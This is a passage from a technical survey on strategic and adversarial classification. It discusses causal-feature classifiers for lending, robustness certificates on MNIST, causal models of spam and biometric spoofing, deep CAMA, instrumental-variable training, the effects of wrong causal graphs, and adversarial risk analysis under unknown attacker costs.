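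On the card fraud data, the full method moved 13.8% of users from the bad class to the good one. But users' average welfare, measured as the value of the verdict minus the cost of their changes, was −0.65, compared with −0.16 under the method that assumed fixed outcomes. A classifier can evidently be more accurate and encourage more improvement while leaving users worse off.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld used features from real datasets, but they simulated the responses and generated the outcomes from their own function. They also specified for the method which features were causal, so the results show what a lender could gain if it knew this.

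### A classifier that uses only causes

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, ask when a lender should ignore spurious features altogether. Their causal graph contains a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that affects both the outcome and a spurious feature:

```
income  --->  repayment  <---  hidden circumstances  --->  education
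```

In their example, the hidden circumstances are an applicant's socioeconomic status. Education helps predict repayment because it is evidence of that status, but in this graph gaining another qualification wouldn't make anyone more likely to repay.

A numerical example from their appendix, rescaled here to the incomes used above, shows what the lender can gain by ignoring education. Incomes are spread evenly between 20 and 60. Half the applicants have favourable hidden circumstances and repay if they earn at least 30, while the others need at least 40. Between 30 and 40, which Góis and colleagues call the ambiguous region, income alone doesn't determine whether an applicant repays.

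If nobody responds to the classifier, a threshold of 40 wrongly rejects the 12.5% of applicants who have incomes in the ambiguous region and favourable circumstances. If applicants are willing to raise their incomes by 10, everyone in that region moves up to 40 and repays, whatever their circumstances. Those below 30 can't reach the threshold and would default if given a loan, so the classifier now makes no errors. It also makes none if applicants are willing to raise their incomes by more than the lender expected, since anyone who reaches 40 repays.

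A lender that also used education would approve some well-qualified applicants with incomes below 40. Others could then add a qualification, get approved, and default. In the example, the linear classifier that works best when applicants don't respond to it approves 87% of them once they do, and 16% of all applicants get a loan and default. The classifier that uses income alone approves 75%, all of whom repay. Applicants are better off on average with the lender that uses income alone if the harm to them from a default is at least about 86% of what the loan is worth to them.

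The general theorem says that a classifier with zero error exists under these conditions:

- The causal features and the hidden variable together determine the outcome exactly, with no element of chance.
- Small changes in a causal feature never make the underlying score jump, and raising the feature always pushes the score in the same direction, whatever the hidden variable.
- Everyone in the ambiguous region can reach, by a change of limited size, a point where the outcome is good for every value of the hidden variable.
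- People know the classifier, choose the least costly change that gets them approved, and pay in proportion to a standard measure of distance. They are all willing to go far enough to leave the ambiguous region.

The last condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In the example, the best linear classifier uses income alone once people will raise their incomes by about 6.7, although it makes some errors at that point. If they will only raise their incomes by less than that, the best linear classifier also uses education.

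A real lender would find these conditions hard to meet. Illness or redundancy can make almost any borrower default, so there may be no income at which repayment is certain. Many applicants can't raise their incomes by a quarter, even to get the loan. The theorem also requires the lender to observe the cause itself, which here is real income. A forged payslip changes recorded income but not real income, so recorded income is only an effect of real income and counts as a spurious feature. A lender that reads payslips has the guarantee only if it can detect forgeries.

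### When chance affects the outcome

Góis and colleagues then let repayment depend partly on chance. Let $g$ be the true probability that an applicant repays, given her income and hidden circumstances. The classifier now outputs a probability of repayment, and its loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% has a loss of 1 bit whether or not she repays. A forecast of 99% has a loss of about 0.01 bits if she repays and 6.6 bits if she doesn't.

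Let $\hat f$ be the best classifier for the data from before anyone responds, and $f^*$ the best one for the data after people respond to $\hat f$. Both come from the same family, such as all classifiers that use only income. The expected loss of $\hat f$ after people respond is the sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f^*)\big]}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[g\log_2\frac{f^*}{\hat f} + (1-g)\log_2\frac{1-f^*}{1-\hat f}\Big]}_{\text{transfer error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(g)\big]}_{\text{chance}}$$

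KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a forecast is from the true probability. $H$ is the entropy, the uncertainty that would remain even if the lender knew everything about the applicant. The transfer error comes from having trained on old data.

A classifier that uses only causal features has no transfer error, because the repayment rate at each income stays the same when people move. This is Horowitz and Rosenfeld's covariate shift. The missing information is at most $H(U)$, the entropy of the hidden variable $U$, and Góis and colleagues bound the total loss by $H(U) + H(Y\mid X)$. The bound requires that the family of classifiers contains the true repayment rates and that training has found them. It also needs income to be independent of the hidden circumstances, as it is in their graph. This is doubtful in their own example, since socioeconomic status probably affects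 income too. (The zero-error theorem doesn't need this independence, because it moves people to incomes at which everyone repays.)

The bound is a weak guarantee of accuracy. For a yes-or-no outcome, a classifier that forecasts the true repayment rate at each income has an expected loss of at most 1 bit, but a lender could achieve that by forecasting 50% for everyone. The absence of transfer error is more useful. It means that if the classifier forecasts an 80% chance of repayment at some income, 80% of the applicants with that income will repay, even after people have responded to the classifier.

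A classifier that also uses education has no such protection. Suppose the lender approves applicants whose forecast is at least 99%, and people reach that level by adding qualifications. They do no more than they have to, so the classifier gives each of them a forecast of exactly 99%. If half of them repay, the average loss is 3.3 bits. With a threshold of 99.9%, it would be 5.0 bits, and it grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%.

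The growth comes from overconfidence, since half of these applicants default in either case. A lender that never forecast more than 99% or less than 1% would cap its loss at 6.6 bits. The result also describes the worst case, and many classifiers that use spurious features will do better. In the simulations by Góis and colleagues, a classifier that used both features did much worse than the causal one when the spurious feature was easier to change, but slightly better when the spurious feature was much harder to change. It did better in that case because education still carried information about people's hidden circumstances, which a causal classifier never uses.

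The evidence for this comes from data the researchers generated wholly or partly themselves. In the first set of experiments, they drew every variable from a formula that matched their graph. As people became willing to make larger changes, the best linear classifier put less weight on the spurious feature and eventually none. In the second set, they took incomes and ages from a public credit dataset but generated the hidden variable and repayment by formula. They also simulated the applicants' responses, which could include changing their age, the spurious feature. The results matched the theory in both sets, but neither can show whether real repayment has a bounded ambiguous region.

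### A 3 that becomes a 5

Nobody responds strategically in the standard image benchmarks, but the same mistake occurs there when the perturbation set is too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. The altered image was still inside a perturbation set of a commonly used size. A classifier that is robust on this set must still label the image a 3.

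They looked for such images systematically in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each test image, a program found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it without exceeding the limit on each pixel. The researchers also altered some images by hand. They then asked people to label the results, and counted a label as changed if more than 70% agreed on a new digit. The limits in the table are on a scale where black and white differ by 1.

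| Largest change per pixel | Label changed, automated | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One published classifier gave the correct answer, with a certificate for the limit of 0.4, on 87% of the test images. It agreed with people on only 60% of the images altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificates were valid, but they caused the errors by guaranteeing that the classifier would keep its old answer after the right answer had changed.

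A smaller limit doesn't fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that even classifiers made robust to changes below 0.1 were more likely than undefended ones to miss that one digit had been changed into another. A small limit also excludes large changes that leave the digit the same. For example, shifting a whole 3 sideways can alter more pixels than turning it into a 5, so a classifier trained with a limit low enough to exclude the 5 may still fail on the shifted 3.

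The robust risk can allow for changed labels if $y(x')$, the correct label for the altered input, replaces $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)} L\big(\theta, x', y(x')\big)\Big]$$

Training then needs the correct label for every input an attacker could produce. Tramèr and colleagues prove that it is as hard as the original task to find a distance measure that would avoid this problem, one under which images of the same digit are always closer to each other than to any other digit. Anyone who had such a measure could classify every image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. For images, a designer can at least show people the most heavily altered members of Δ(x) and ask whether the label still holds. A lender can't check a loan this way, because nobody knows whether an applicant with a new income will repay until she has had the loan for some time.

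## What fails when the assumed causal structure is wrong?

The lender who judged applicants by income alone could safely ignore education because, in that example, an extra qualification had no effect on repayment. In practice, designers have to decide which arrows to draw in the causal graph, usually from what they know about the application. Past records often fit several graphs equally well, so a designer can draw a wrong arrow without any sign of it in the data.

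### A variable for the attack

One simple causal model of evasion adds a variable that records whether anyone has manipulated the input. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2011), in *Design of robust classifiers for adversarial environments*, used such a model to design generative classifiers, which learn what each class looks like and then work out which class better explains a new input. They tried it on spam filtering and biometric identity checks. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, give a later version of the graph:

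```
class  --->  features  <---  attack
  |                            ^
  +----------------------------+
```

If $a$ says whether someone has manipulated the input, the graph corresponds to

$$p(x,y,a) = p(y)\,p(a\mid y)\,p(x\mid y,a)$$

For spam, let π be the share of messages that senders have altered. The distribution of features in spam is then a mixture:

$$p(x\mid \text{spam}) = (1-\pi)\,p(x\mid \text{spam, unaltered}) + \pi\,p(x\mid \text{spam, altered})$$

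A designer can fit the unaltered part to past mail. That mail may contain no examples of a future attack, so the designer has to supply the altered part and π, for instance by simulating an attacker. The filter then compares how well its models of spam and legitimate mail fit a new message.

The 2011 version reversed the causal arrow between class and attack. Suppose 40 of 100 messages are spam, and senders have disguised 10 of those 40. Both versions fit these numbers, but they make different predictions if disguises become twice as common. If the class influences the attack, 40 messages are still spam, but 20 of them are now disguised. If the attack influences the class, a third of the 80 undisguised messages are still spam, so total spam rises to about 47. Which prediction is right depends on whether spammers are disguising more of their usual spam or sending more spam, and we can't tell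 which from the old mail.

A causal model can also have the right arrows but the wrong probabilities. Systems that check both a face and a fingerprint combine the two scores, and their designers had often made the worst-case assumption that a fake fingerprint would score exactly like a real one. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, tested such systems with actual fakes. They confirmed that an impostor could get in by faking only the face or only the fingerprint, but found that the worst-case assumption can be too pessimistic. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, add that this assumption led designers to choose less effective rules for combining the scores.

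Suppose one attempt in a hundred uses a fake fingerprint, and someone scores well on the fingerprint but badly on the face. Genuine users get this result 5% of the time, perhaps because of poor light. If fakes were as good as real fingers, impostors would get it 90% of the time, and the chance that this attempt is an attack would be 15%. If most fakes are poor and impostors get it only 40% of the time, the chance is about 7%. A system that refuses any attempt with more than a 10% chance of being an attack would therefore turn away genuine users because its designer overestimated the quality of the fakes.

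### Manipulation as an intervention

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, apply the same idea to neural networks. Their model, deep CAMA, treats an image of a handwritten digit as the effect of three separate causes:

```
digit  --->  image  <---  writing style
               ^
               |
         manipulation
```

The manipulation $M$ covers anything an outsider can change, such as the digit's position. Zhang and colleagues define a valid attack as an intervention on $M$, meaning that someone sets $M$ directly and leaves the digit $Y$ and the style $Z$ unchanged. The process that turns these three causes into an image is the same for every value of $M$, so a network that has learned this process should be able to recognise a digit after an unfamiliar manipulation.

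Training on unaltered images fixes $M$ at zero, written $do(m=0)$, and maximises a lower bound on the probability of the images and their labels:

$$\log p(x,y\mid do(m{=}0)) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x,y,m=0)}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid y,z,m{=}0)\,p(y)\,p(z)}{q(z\mid x,y,m{=}0)}\right]$$

Here $q$ is a second network that estimates the writing style from the image and its label. To classify a new image, deep CAMA estimates the manipulation, then calculates for each of the ten digits how probable the image would be if that digit had produced it. After training, it can also adapt to manipulated images without labels, using a fine-tuning step that adjusts the parts of the network that deal with $M$ and leaves those for the digit and the style unchanged.

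Training an ordinary network on vertically shifted digits made it worse at recognising horizontally shifted ones. Deep CAMA kept its accuracy on one kind of shift when trained on the other. When both were trained only on unshifted digits, deep CAMA did slightly better than the ordinary network on shifted ones, and fine-tuning it on as little as 1% of the shifted test images made the advantage clear. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points on digits altered by two standard gradient attacks.

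The results on gradient attacks deserve less trust than those on shifts. A gradient attack uses the correct label to choose its changes, so the digit influences the manipulation, but the assumed causal graph has no arrow from one to the other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design excludes these attacks. In a further test, on photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, they prepared the attacks first, then fine-tuned the network on the altered images and classified the same images again. An attacker who allowed for the fine-tuning might do better. Deep CAMA classified 88.85% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary network. Generative classifiers of this type get fewer than half of the images right when all ten CIFAR-10 categories are included.

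### Testing deep CAMA with the wrong graph

A version of deep CAMA for other kinds of data needs a more detailed graph. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient is ill. Age may be a cause of the illness, and a high temperature is an effect. Recent exercise also raises temperature, so it is what statisticians call a co-parent, another cause of the same effect. If $a$ stands for the causes of $y$, $x$ for its effects and $c$ for the co-parents, then

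$$p(y\mid a,x,c) \;\propto\; p(y\mid a)\,p(x\mid y,c)$$

A patient who exercises before the appointment changes both $c$ and $x$, but $p(x\mid y,c)$ stays the same. A model that has learned this distribution correctly can therefore attribute the high temperature to the exercise.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 cases generated by formula, each with ten effects and five co-parents. When they shifted the co-parents, an ordinary network's accuracy fell drastically, while deep CAMA's barely changed. They then gave deep CAMA wrong graphs. In one test, they labelled some effects as co-parents. Accuracy fell, but deep CAMA remained more robust than the ordinary network as long as not too many effects were mislabelled. In the other, they swapped effects with co-parents. One swapped pair did little harm, but further swaps made the model significantly less robust.

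The formula suggests why only one of the two mistakes helps an attacker. Suppose 90% of ill patients cough and 10% of healthy ones do, so a cough should multiply the odds of illness by 9. Treating the cough as a co-parent discards this evidence, which makes the model less accurate but doesn't give an attacker a new way to fool it. Treating exercise as an effect of illness leaves out the arrow from exercise to temperature. The model then counts a high temperature after exercise as a full sign of illness, so anyone who wants a false diagnosis can get one by exercising. Swapping the roles of cough and exercise makes both mistakes.

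### An instrument for adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training learns associations between altered images and their labels, and Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, argue that some of these associations are spurious. To remove them, they borrow a method that economists use when they can't observe a confounder. The economist David Card wanted to know how much education raises earnings. Comparing people with more and less education could mislead him, because ability might affect both. He therefore used a third variable, called an instrument, which was whether people had grown up near a college:

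```
nearness to college  --->  education  --->  earnings
                               ^               ^
                               |               |
                               +--- ability ---+
```

Suppose people who live near a college get an extra half-year of education on average and earn 1,000 more per year. If nearness affects earnings only through education, each year of education must add 2,000. But if richer families also tend to live near colleges, and family wealth adds another 500 to earnings, the earnings difference would be 1,500, and the same calculation would give 3,000 per year of education. A researcher couldn't detect the mistake from records of nearness, education and earnings alone.

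Kim and colleagues apply this to the features inside a network. Their instrument $Z$ is the difference between a network's internal features for an altered image and for the original. The altered features take the place of education, and the place of earnings goes to what they call causal features, those that still lead to the correct label under attack. One network, $h$, estimates the causal features, while another, $g$, searches for the variations that make this hardest:

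$$\min_h\,\max_g\;\; \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\big\{G - \Omega\big(h(g(Z))\big)\big\}\cdot\Omega\big(g(Z)\big)\Big] - \big|\mathbb{E}_Z[Z - g(Z)]\big|^2$$

$G$ is the logarithm of the correct label, and Ω converts features into predicted log-probabilities, so the expression in curly brackets is the error that remains when the network uses $h$'s features. The last term keeps $g$'s variations close, on average, to those of real attacks. Kim and colleagues report that building the estimated features into existing defences makes those defences more robust.

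The method has a causal justification only if $Z$ is a valid instrument, which requires it to be unrelated to the hidden confounders. Kim and colleagues defend their choice of $Z$ by arguing that the difference in features, without the original features, is irrelevant to the prediction. This argument addresses whether $Z$ affects the outcome directly, but not whether it is related to the confounders. An attack is designed to exploit the network's weaknesses, and they list some of these weaknesses, such as excessive linearity, as possible confounders. $Z$ therefore probably depends on the confounders, much as living near a college may depend on family wealth. The method may still produce more robust networks, but the evidence for that has to come from testing them against strong attacks, not from the causal graph.

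### Predicting from causes or from effects

A lender who uses income to predict repayment predicts an effect from one of its causes. Spam filters and digit classifiers do the reverse, inferring what somebody meant to send or write from the resulting message or image. Researchers call this anticausal prediction, and some think it makes classifiers more fragile.

When the data change, the repayment rate at a given income stays the same if there is no confounder, but the chance that a message is spam given its words may change. Suppose "madam" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. If half of all mail is spam, a message with "madam" is 95% likely to be spam. If only a tenth of mail is spam, the chance falls to 69%, even though spammers and everyone else write as before. An attacker can also change the words without changing the class. Zhang and colleagues say that ordinary networks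 are easy to fool because they map images straight to labels and pick up irrelevant factors. They recommend learning how the cause produces the effect, then using Bayes' rule to infer the cause from the effect.

Their own results only partly support this. Without fine-tuning, deep CAMA was only slightly better than an ordinary network on shifted digits, and they explicitly don't claim that generative models are more robust to unseen manipulations in that case. Deep CAMA's advantage was much larger against gradient attacks, but those tests are less convincing.

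Some effects are also very hard to fake, such as the script in a malicious PDF, while the record of a cause, such as a payslip, can be easy to fake. A classifier's fragility depends less on whether it predicts from causes or from effects than on which features people can change without giving up what they want. Knowing the direction of prediction still helps the designer work out which probabilities should stay the same after a change.

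### One set of records, three explanations

Designers normally test a classifier on cases held out from the training data, but as Biggio and colleagues point out, an attacker can make future cases differ from these. Applicants who respond to a lender's rule can do the same. A causal guarantee addresses this problem with predictions about how people will change their features and which probabilities will stay the same when they do. If the assumed causal graph is wrong, one of those predictions can fail even though the classifier performs very well on the held-out cases.

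Suppose a lender has records of 100 borrowers. Fifty conscientious people took a budgeting course, and 90% of them repaid. The other fifty didn't take it, and 30% of them repaid. The table gives three explanations that fit these records equally well, and the number of repayments to expect under each from 100 similar people if everyone or no one takes the course.

| What the course does | Everyone takes it | No one takes it |
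|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because conscientious people repay more anyway | 60 | 60 |
| Raises each person's chance of repaying by 20 percentage points | 70 | 50 |
| Raises each person's chance of repaying to 90% | 90 | 30 |

**The lender treats a spurious feature as a cause.** Suppose the first explanation is true, but the lender believes the third and accepts everyone who takes the course. All 100 take it, and 60 repay instead of the expected 90. The guarantee fails because it depended on people who take the course always repaying at a 90% rate. Testing on held-back records wouldn't reveal the mistake, since 90% of past borrowers who took the course repaid, so the lender finds out only when the new loans go bad.

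The same mistake can make a strict lender look better for applicants than it is. Góis and colleagues work out when applicants gain, on average, if a lender starts to anticipate their responses. The harm from a default, multiplied by the share of applicants spared one, has to exceed the applicants' extra costs plus the value of the loans they no longer get. Suppose a loan is worth 1, the stricter rule adds 0.05 to the average applicant's costs, and 25% of applicants lose their approval. The rule spares 40% of applicants a default, half because they are now refused and half because they really improve instead of gaming the classifier. Applicants then gain if a default does more than 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 of harm. If the improvement is spurious, the second half still default, and the harm has to exceed 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. When the harm is between 0.75 and 1.5, a lender with the wrong graph would conclude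 that its rule helps applicants, although it makes them worse off on average.

**A cause treated as spurious.** Suppose the course does raise repayment to 90% and the lender ignores it. The fifty people who haven't taken it have no reason to start, so 15 of them repay instead of 45, and 30 repayments are lost. Later applicants may all skip the course, and then only 30 in 100 will repay. The lender's forecast for the first group can still be exactly right, because 60 of the 100 do repay, but the lender was wrong to assume that ignoring the course does no harm. The loss doesn't show up in held-back records or in the new loans, because no one takes the course in order to get a loan. This makes the error harder to discover than the opposite one, which produces unexpected defaults.

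**A missing confounder.** If the second explanation is true, the lender is right to draw an arrow from the course to repayment, but the graph also needs conscientiousness, which affects both. Without it, the lender attributes the whole difference of 60 percentage points to the course, which accounts for only 20. When everyone takes the course, 70 repay instead of the expected 90. The guarantee fails at the same point as when the course does nothing, because the repayment rate among people who take the course falls as others join them. Tests on held-back records again show no problem. This mistake is easier to make than treating a purely spurious feature as a cause, because the lender may have good evidence that the course works and still be wrong about how much.

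### A missing arrow between features

Changing one feature often changes another. For example, editing a program to alter one feature can alter others as a side effect, and a patient who exercises also changes their temperature. If the causal graph leaves out such an arrow, the designer predicts the wrong feature vectors after people respond.

Suppose a lender considers income and existing debts, and assumes that neither affects the other. The lender expects applicants to raise their incomes by 10 and leave their debts unchanged. In reality, many raise their incomes by taking a job further away, and borrow money for a car to get there. If the lender has learned the correct repayment rate for every combination of income and debt, each decision is still as accurate as before. But fewer applicants qualify than the lender planned for, and applicants now have combinations of income and debt for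 which there may be few past records.

The consequences can be worse for an evasion guarantee, because if we wrongly predict where an input x can move, the set Δ(x) is wrong. Biggio and colleagues simulate changes to spam directly on the feature vector, which is reasonable when each feature records a single word. But they warn that an attacker can't change correlated features independently.

Ordinary test data can give a partial warning that the assumed causal graph is wrong. If income and debts are correlated in the records, the graph may be missing an arrow, but the lender can't tell from the correlation whether earning more leads people to borrow or whether something else affects both. A malware analyst can settle such questions by editing files, but a lender can't raise an applicant's income to see what happens to her debts.

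### When the other class adapts too

Like Dalvi's group, Biggio and colleagues assume in their spam, biometric and network-intrusion examples that nobody manipulates legitimate inputs. This may not hold for email, because a newsletter publisher or small firm whose mail keeps ending up in spam folders has a reason to change it.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a filter blocks a message when the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1. Disguised spam often contains a certain pair of innocent words. The pair appears in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, so the odds for a message containing it are 8 to 1, and the filter blocks it. If honest senders start using the same words to get their mail delivered, the share in legitimate mail might rise to 4%. The odds are then 2 to 1, but a filter whose estimates come from old mail still puts them at 8 to 1 and blocks every message with the pair.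 The filter fails because it relies on $p(x\mid\text{legitimate})$ staying the same. Held-out test mail doesn't reveal the error because it comes from before the change. New mail would reveal it, but only if somebody checks the blocked messages and labels the legitimate ones.

Deep CAMA's graph assumes that manipulation is equally common in every class, so it ignores useful evidence when mostly spammers manipulate their messages. Suppose 40 of 100 messages are spam, and senders have deliberately misspelled words in half of the spam and 2% of the legitimate mail. The misspelling alone makes a message 94% likely to be spam, but a model without an arrow from class to manipulation would leave the probability at 40%. Adding the arrow creates a different risk. If spammers stop misspelling words, a filter that learned the old pattern still counts correct spelling as evidence that a message is legitimate.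 Based on spelling alone, it gives a correctly spelled message a 25% chance of being spam, although the true probability is back to about 40%.

### Finding a wrong arrow before deployment

A designer who knows that ordinary test data can't reveal these errors might build a special test set. In the method Biggio and colleagues describe, the designer picks a class at random, decides whether an attacker has manipulated the input, and then draws the features from the corresponding distribution, which can come from simulated attacks. This works well for measuring the effect of attacks the designer has thought of. But the test set is based on the same causal graph as the classifier, so if the designer wrongly assumes that honest senders never adapt, the test set won't contain any who do.

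Most of the evidence about wrong graphs is theoretical or simulated. The results for lenders with the wrong arrow follow from arithmetic like that in the course example. Zhang and colleagues tested wrong graphs on data generated from a single formula, because they knew of no real dataset with a known causal graph. Góis and colleagues (2026) assume their graph is correct, but their simulations include a mistake about applicants' budgets, in which applicants are willing to make larger changes than the lender planned for. The classifier that used only the causal feature stayed accurate, while the one that also used the spurious feature did badly. The studies of fake fingerprints and faces used real attacks, but the mistake they found was in the assumed scores.

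An experiment can provide the missing evidence if someone can change the feature. The lender could choose ten people at random from those who haven't taken the course, pay for them to take it, and lend to all of them. If the course does nothing, about three will repay, and if it raises repayment to 90%, about nine will. If the lender concludes that the course works when seven or more repay, it will be wrong about 1% of the time in either case. Detecting a smaller effect takes more people. To distinguish a 50% repayment rate from a 30% one by the usual statistical standards, the lender would need about 93 people who take the course and 93 who don't, and would have to accept the defaults in both groups.

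## Can a classifier be trained without committing to one attack model?

A defender usually has to choose a classifier before finding out which attacker it will face. Suppose there are two rules to choose from. Rule A misclassifies 5% of cases when the attacker is weak and 60% when he is strong. Rule B misclassifies 15% and 25%. If the attacker is strong with probability $p$, the expected errors in per cent are

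$$\text{A: } 5(1-p)+60p = 5+55p, \qquad \text{B: } 15(1-p)+25p = 15+10p$$

Rule B has the lower expected error when $45p > 10$, that is, when $p$ exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. A defender who wants to minimize expected error only needs enough evidence to tell whether $p is above or below 2/9$, not its exact value. A defender who prepares for the worst case compares the rules' worst-case errors, 60% and 25%, and picks B whatever $p$ is.

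He could also try to learn more before choosing. If $p$ is 20%, rule A has an expected error of 16% and rule B of 17%. If he could identify the attacker first and pick the better rule, his expected error would be 9%. Researchers have developed methods for all three approaches, and each relies on its own assumption.

### Averaging over simulated attackers

Adversarial risk analysis, which Ríos Insua and colleagues introduced in 2009, treats the attacker's decision as a random event. The defender estimates its probabilities by simulating many attackers with different goals, costs and beliefs. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, apply this method to the spam game of Dalvi's group. That game assumes each side knows the other's utilities and costs, which they consider unrealistic in security because opponents hide this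 information.

For every message that could have been the original of $x'$, Dalvi's filter works out whether the spammer would turn it into $x'$, and the answer is either yes or no. The new filter uses a probability instead:

$$P_A(x'\mid +) = \sum_{x} P(x\to x'\mid x,+)\,P(x\mid +)$$

To estimate $P(x\to x'\mid x,+)$, a program simulates 1,000 spammers. For each one, it randomly draws what he gains from a delivered message, what he loses from a blocked one, how much each added word reduces his payoff, how much he likes risk, and how likely he thinks the filter is to block each version. It then finds his best disguise for $x$. The estimate is the share of spammers who chose $x'$.

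In the earlier example with words A and B, a defender who put the cost of a word at 1.25 or more wrongly predicted that the spammer would leave the message alone. Suppose the defender instead treats every cost between 0.5 and 2 as equally likely. The spammer adds the words if they cost less than 1.25 each, which is true for half of that range. The filter assigns half of the original message's probability to the disguised version and leaves half with the original, whereas Dalvi's filter has to assign all of it to one or the other.

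The spammer's beliefs are the hardest part to simulate, because his expectations of the filter depend on what he thinks the defender expects from him, and so on indefinitely. Naveiro and colleagues stop at the first step and draw his beliefs from a distribution centred on the filter's estimate.

They tested the method on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, against a spammer who could add one word to each message. It classified 91.9% of the messages correctly and missed 17.7% of the spam, while naive Bayes classified 76.1% correctly and missed 50% of the spam. When the spammer could add two words, naive Bayes missed every spam message in the Enron and Ling-Spam collections. A faster version of the method missed 30.5% of the spam in Enron and 5.7% in Ling-Spam.

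The new filter did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on unattacked mail. This is partly because the simulated spammers face only a small penalty for adding a word and nearly always do so, so the filter can pass legitimate mail that resembles undisguised spam, as Dalvi's did.

Naveiro and colleagues compared the new method with one that assumes common knowledge by giving the spammer beliefs about the filter that differed from those the defender had assumed. When the differences were small, the two methods performed about equally well, although the new method did worse if the defender had greatly overstated his uncertainty. When the differences were large, the new method was more accurate, and its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout.

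These tests favour the method because the spammer's true values were always at or near the centre of the defender's distributions, so the defender was uncertain but never systematically wrong. If the true cost of a word is 1 and the defender considers only costs between 1.5 and 2.5, every simulated spammer leaves the message unchanged, and averaging over them doesn't help.

The original method needs a model of how each class produces its features. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) extended it to other classifiers in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks: A Bayesian Approach*. The extended method repeatedly draws a program from a model of unaltered software, simulates an attack on it, and keeps the program if the attacked version resembles the file under inspection. It then averages the classifier's predictions over the programs it kept, since each is plausibly the file's original version.

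They used it to sort programs into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless software. An ordinary classifier was right on 68% of unaltered programs and 52% when the attacker could change one of 76 features. The new method raised accuracy under attack to 66%. A simpler method, which treated every program one feature away as an equally likely original, stayed at 52%. The gain therefore came from simulating the attacker's motives, but the defender's distributions were again centred on the attacker's true values.

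Simulating originals takes too long for large neural networks, so Gallego and colleagues instead randomise the attack during training, varying the size and number of its steps and the network it targets. REPLICANT's varied attacks similarly exposed Android detectors to more combinations of edits. In tests on handwritten digits with two standard gradient attacks, randomising the attack protected a small network better than ordinary adversarial training did. Gallego and colleagues did not report a test with an attack designed for this defence.

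None of these versions assigns probabilities to edits the defender hasn't thought of. With 54 words and no limit on changes, each message could have come from any of $2^{54}$ originals, so Naveiro and colleagues allow only one or two added words. The defender still works from a fixed list of possible edits, as in ordinary adversarial training.

### The worst cost in a family

Some decision-makers have no good basis for assigning probabilities to people's costs of changing their features. They also can't learn these costs by trial and error, because a single bad round of loans or vaccinations would do too much harm. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a learner who must choose one classifier and can't revise it. As in the game with known costs, people change their features if the benefit exceeds the cost.

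Suppose half of a lender's applicants are good borrowers with a score of 55 and half are bad borrowers with a score of 45. All of them can raise their scores by up to $m$ points to get a loan, without becoming more likely to repay. To approve only the good borrowers, the lender needs a threshold above $45+m$ and no higher than $55+m$. That range is above 55 and up to 65 if $m$ is 10, and above 70 and up to 80 if $m$ is 25. A lender who expects $m$ to be 10 when it is 25 approves everyone, and a lender who makes the opposite mistake rejects everyone, so half of the decisions are wrong in either case.

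It isn't always safe to overestimate how much people can change their features. Overestimating is safer for a malware detector, because people who write harmless files don't need to change anything. In the lending example, good borrowers also have to raise their scores to reach the threshold, and a lender who overestimates may set it too high for them to reach.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any two different cost functions of the kind they study, however similar, there is a population on which every classifier that makes no errors under one cost function does badly under the other. Such error-free classifiers exist for both cost functions. They construct this population by placing the good and bad cases closer together than the error in predicted movement. The result therefore rules out a guarantee for all populations, but it doesn't show that a slightly wrong cost function usually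 causes serious errors.

They also derive a formula for two equally common classes whose features follow normal distributions. According to the formula, if the best classifier errs on 2.3% of cases, being off by half a standard deviation about how far people move adds 1.4 percentage points to the error rate. Being off by one standard deviation adds 5.7 points, and being off by two adds 22.7 points.

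When a feature is easy to change, a small error in estimating the cost of changing it can cause a large error in predicting how far people will move. Suppose approval is worth 1. If each unit of change costs 1.00, people will move up to 1 unit, and a lender who estimates the cost at 1.05 expects them to move up to 0.95. If each unit costs 0.10 and the lender estimates 0.05, the error in cost is the same size, but the lender expects people to move up to 20 units instead of 10. With many features, such errors can add up.

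For a linear classifier with weights $\beta_j$, let $\sigma_j$ be the cost of changing feature $j$ by one unit. If costs combine in the same way as distances, and people will pay up to $u$ to be approved, the most that anyone can raise their score is

$$u\sqrt{\sum_j \frac{\beta_j^2}{\sigma_j^2}}$$

The classifier's exposure to gaming therefore depends mostly on the weights it gives to features that are easy to change. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld replace the single estimate of each $\sigma_j$ with a range, and write $\mathcal{C}$ for the set of all cost functions within those ranges. Their algorithm finds the cost in $\mathcal{C}$ that is worst for the current classifier, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that cost, and repeats. The search for the worst cost is fast because the cost affects the loss only through the single number above. With high probability, the final classifier $\hat\beta$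 satisfies

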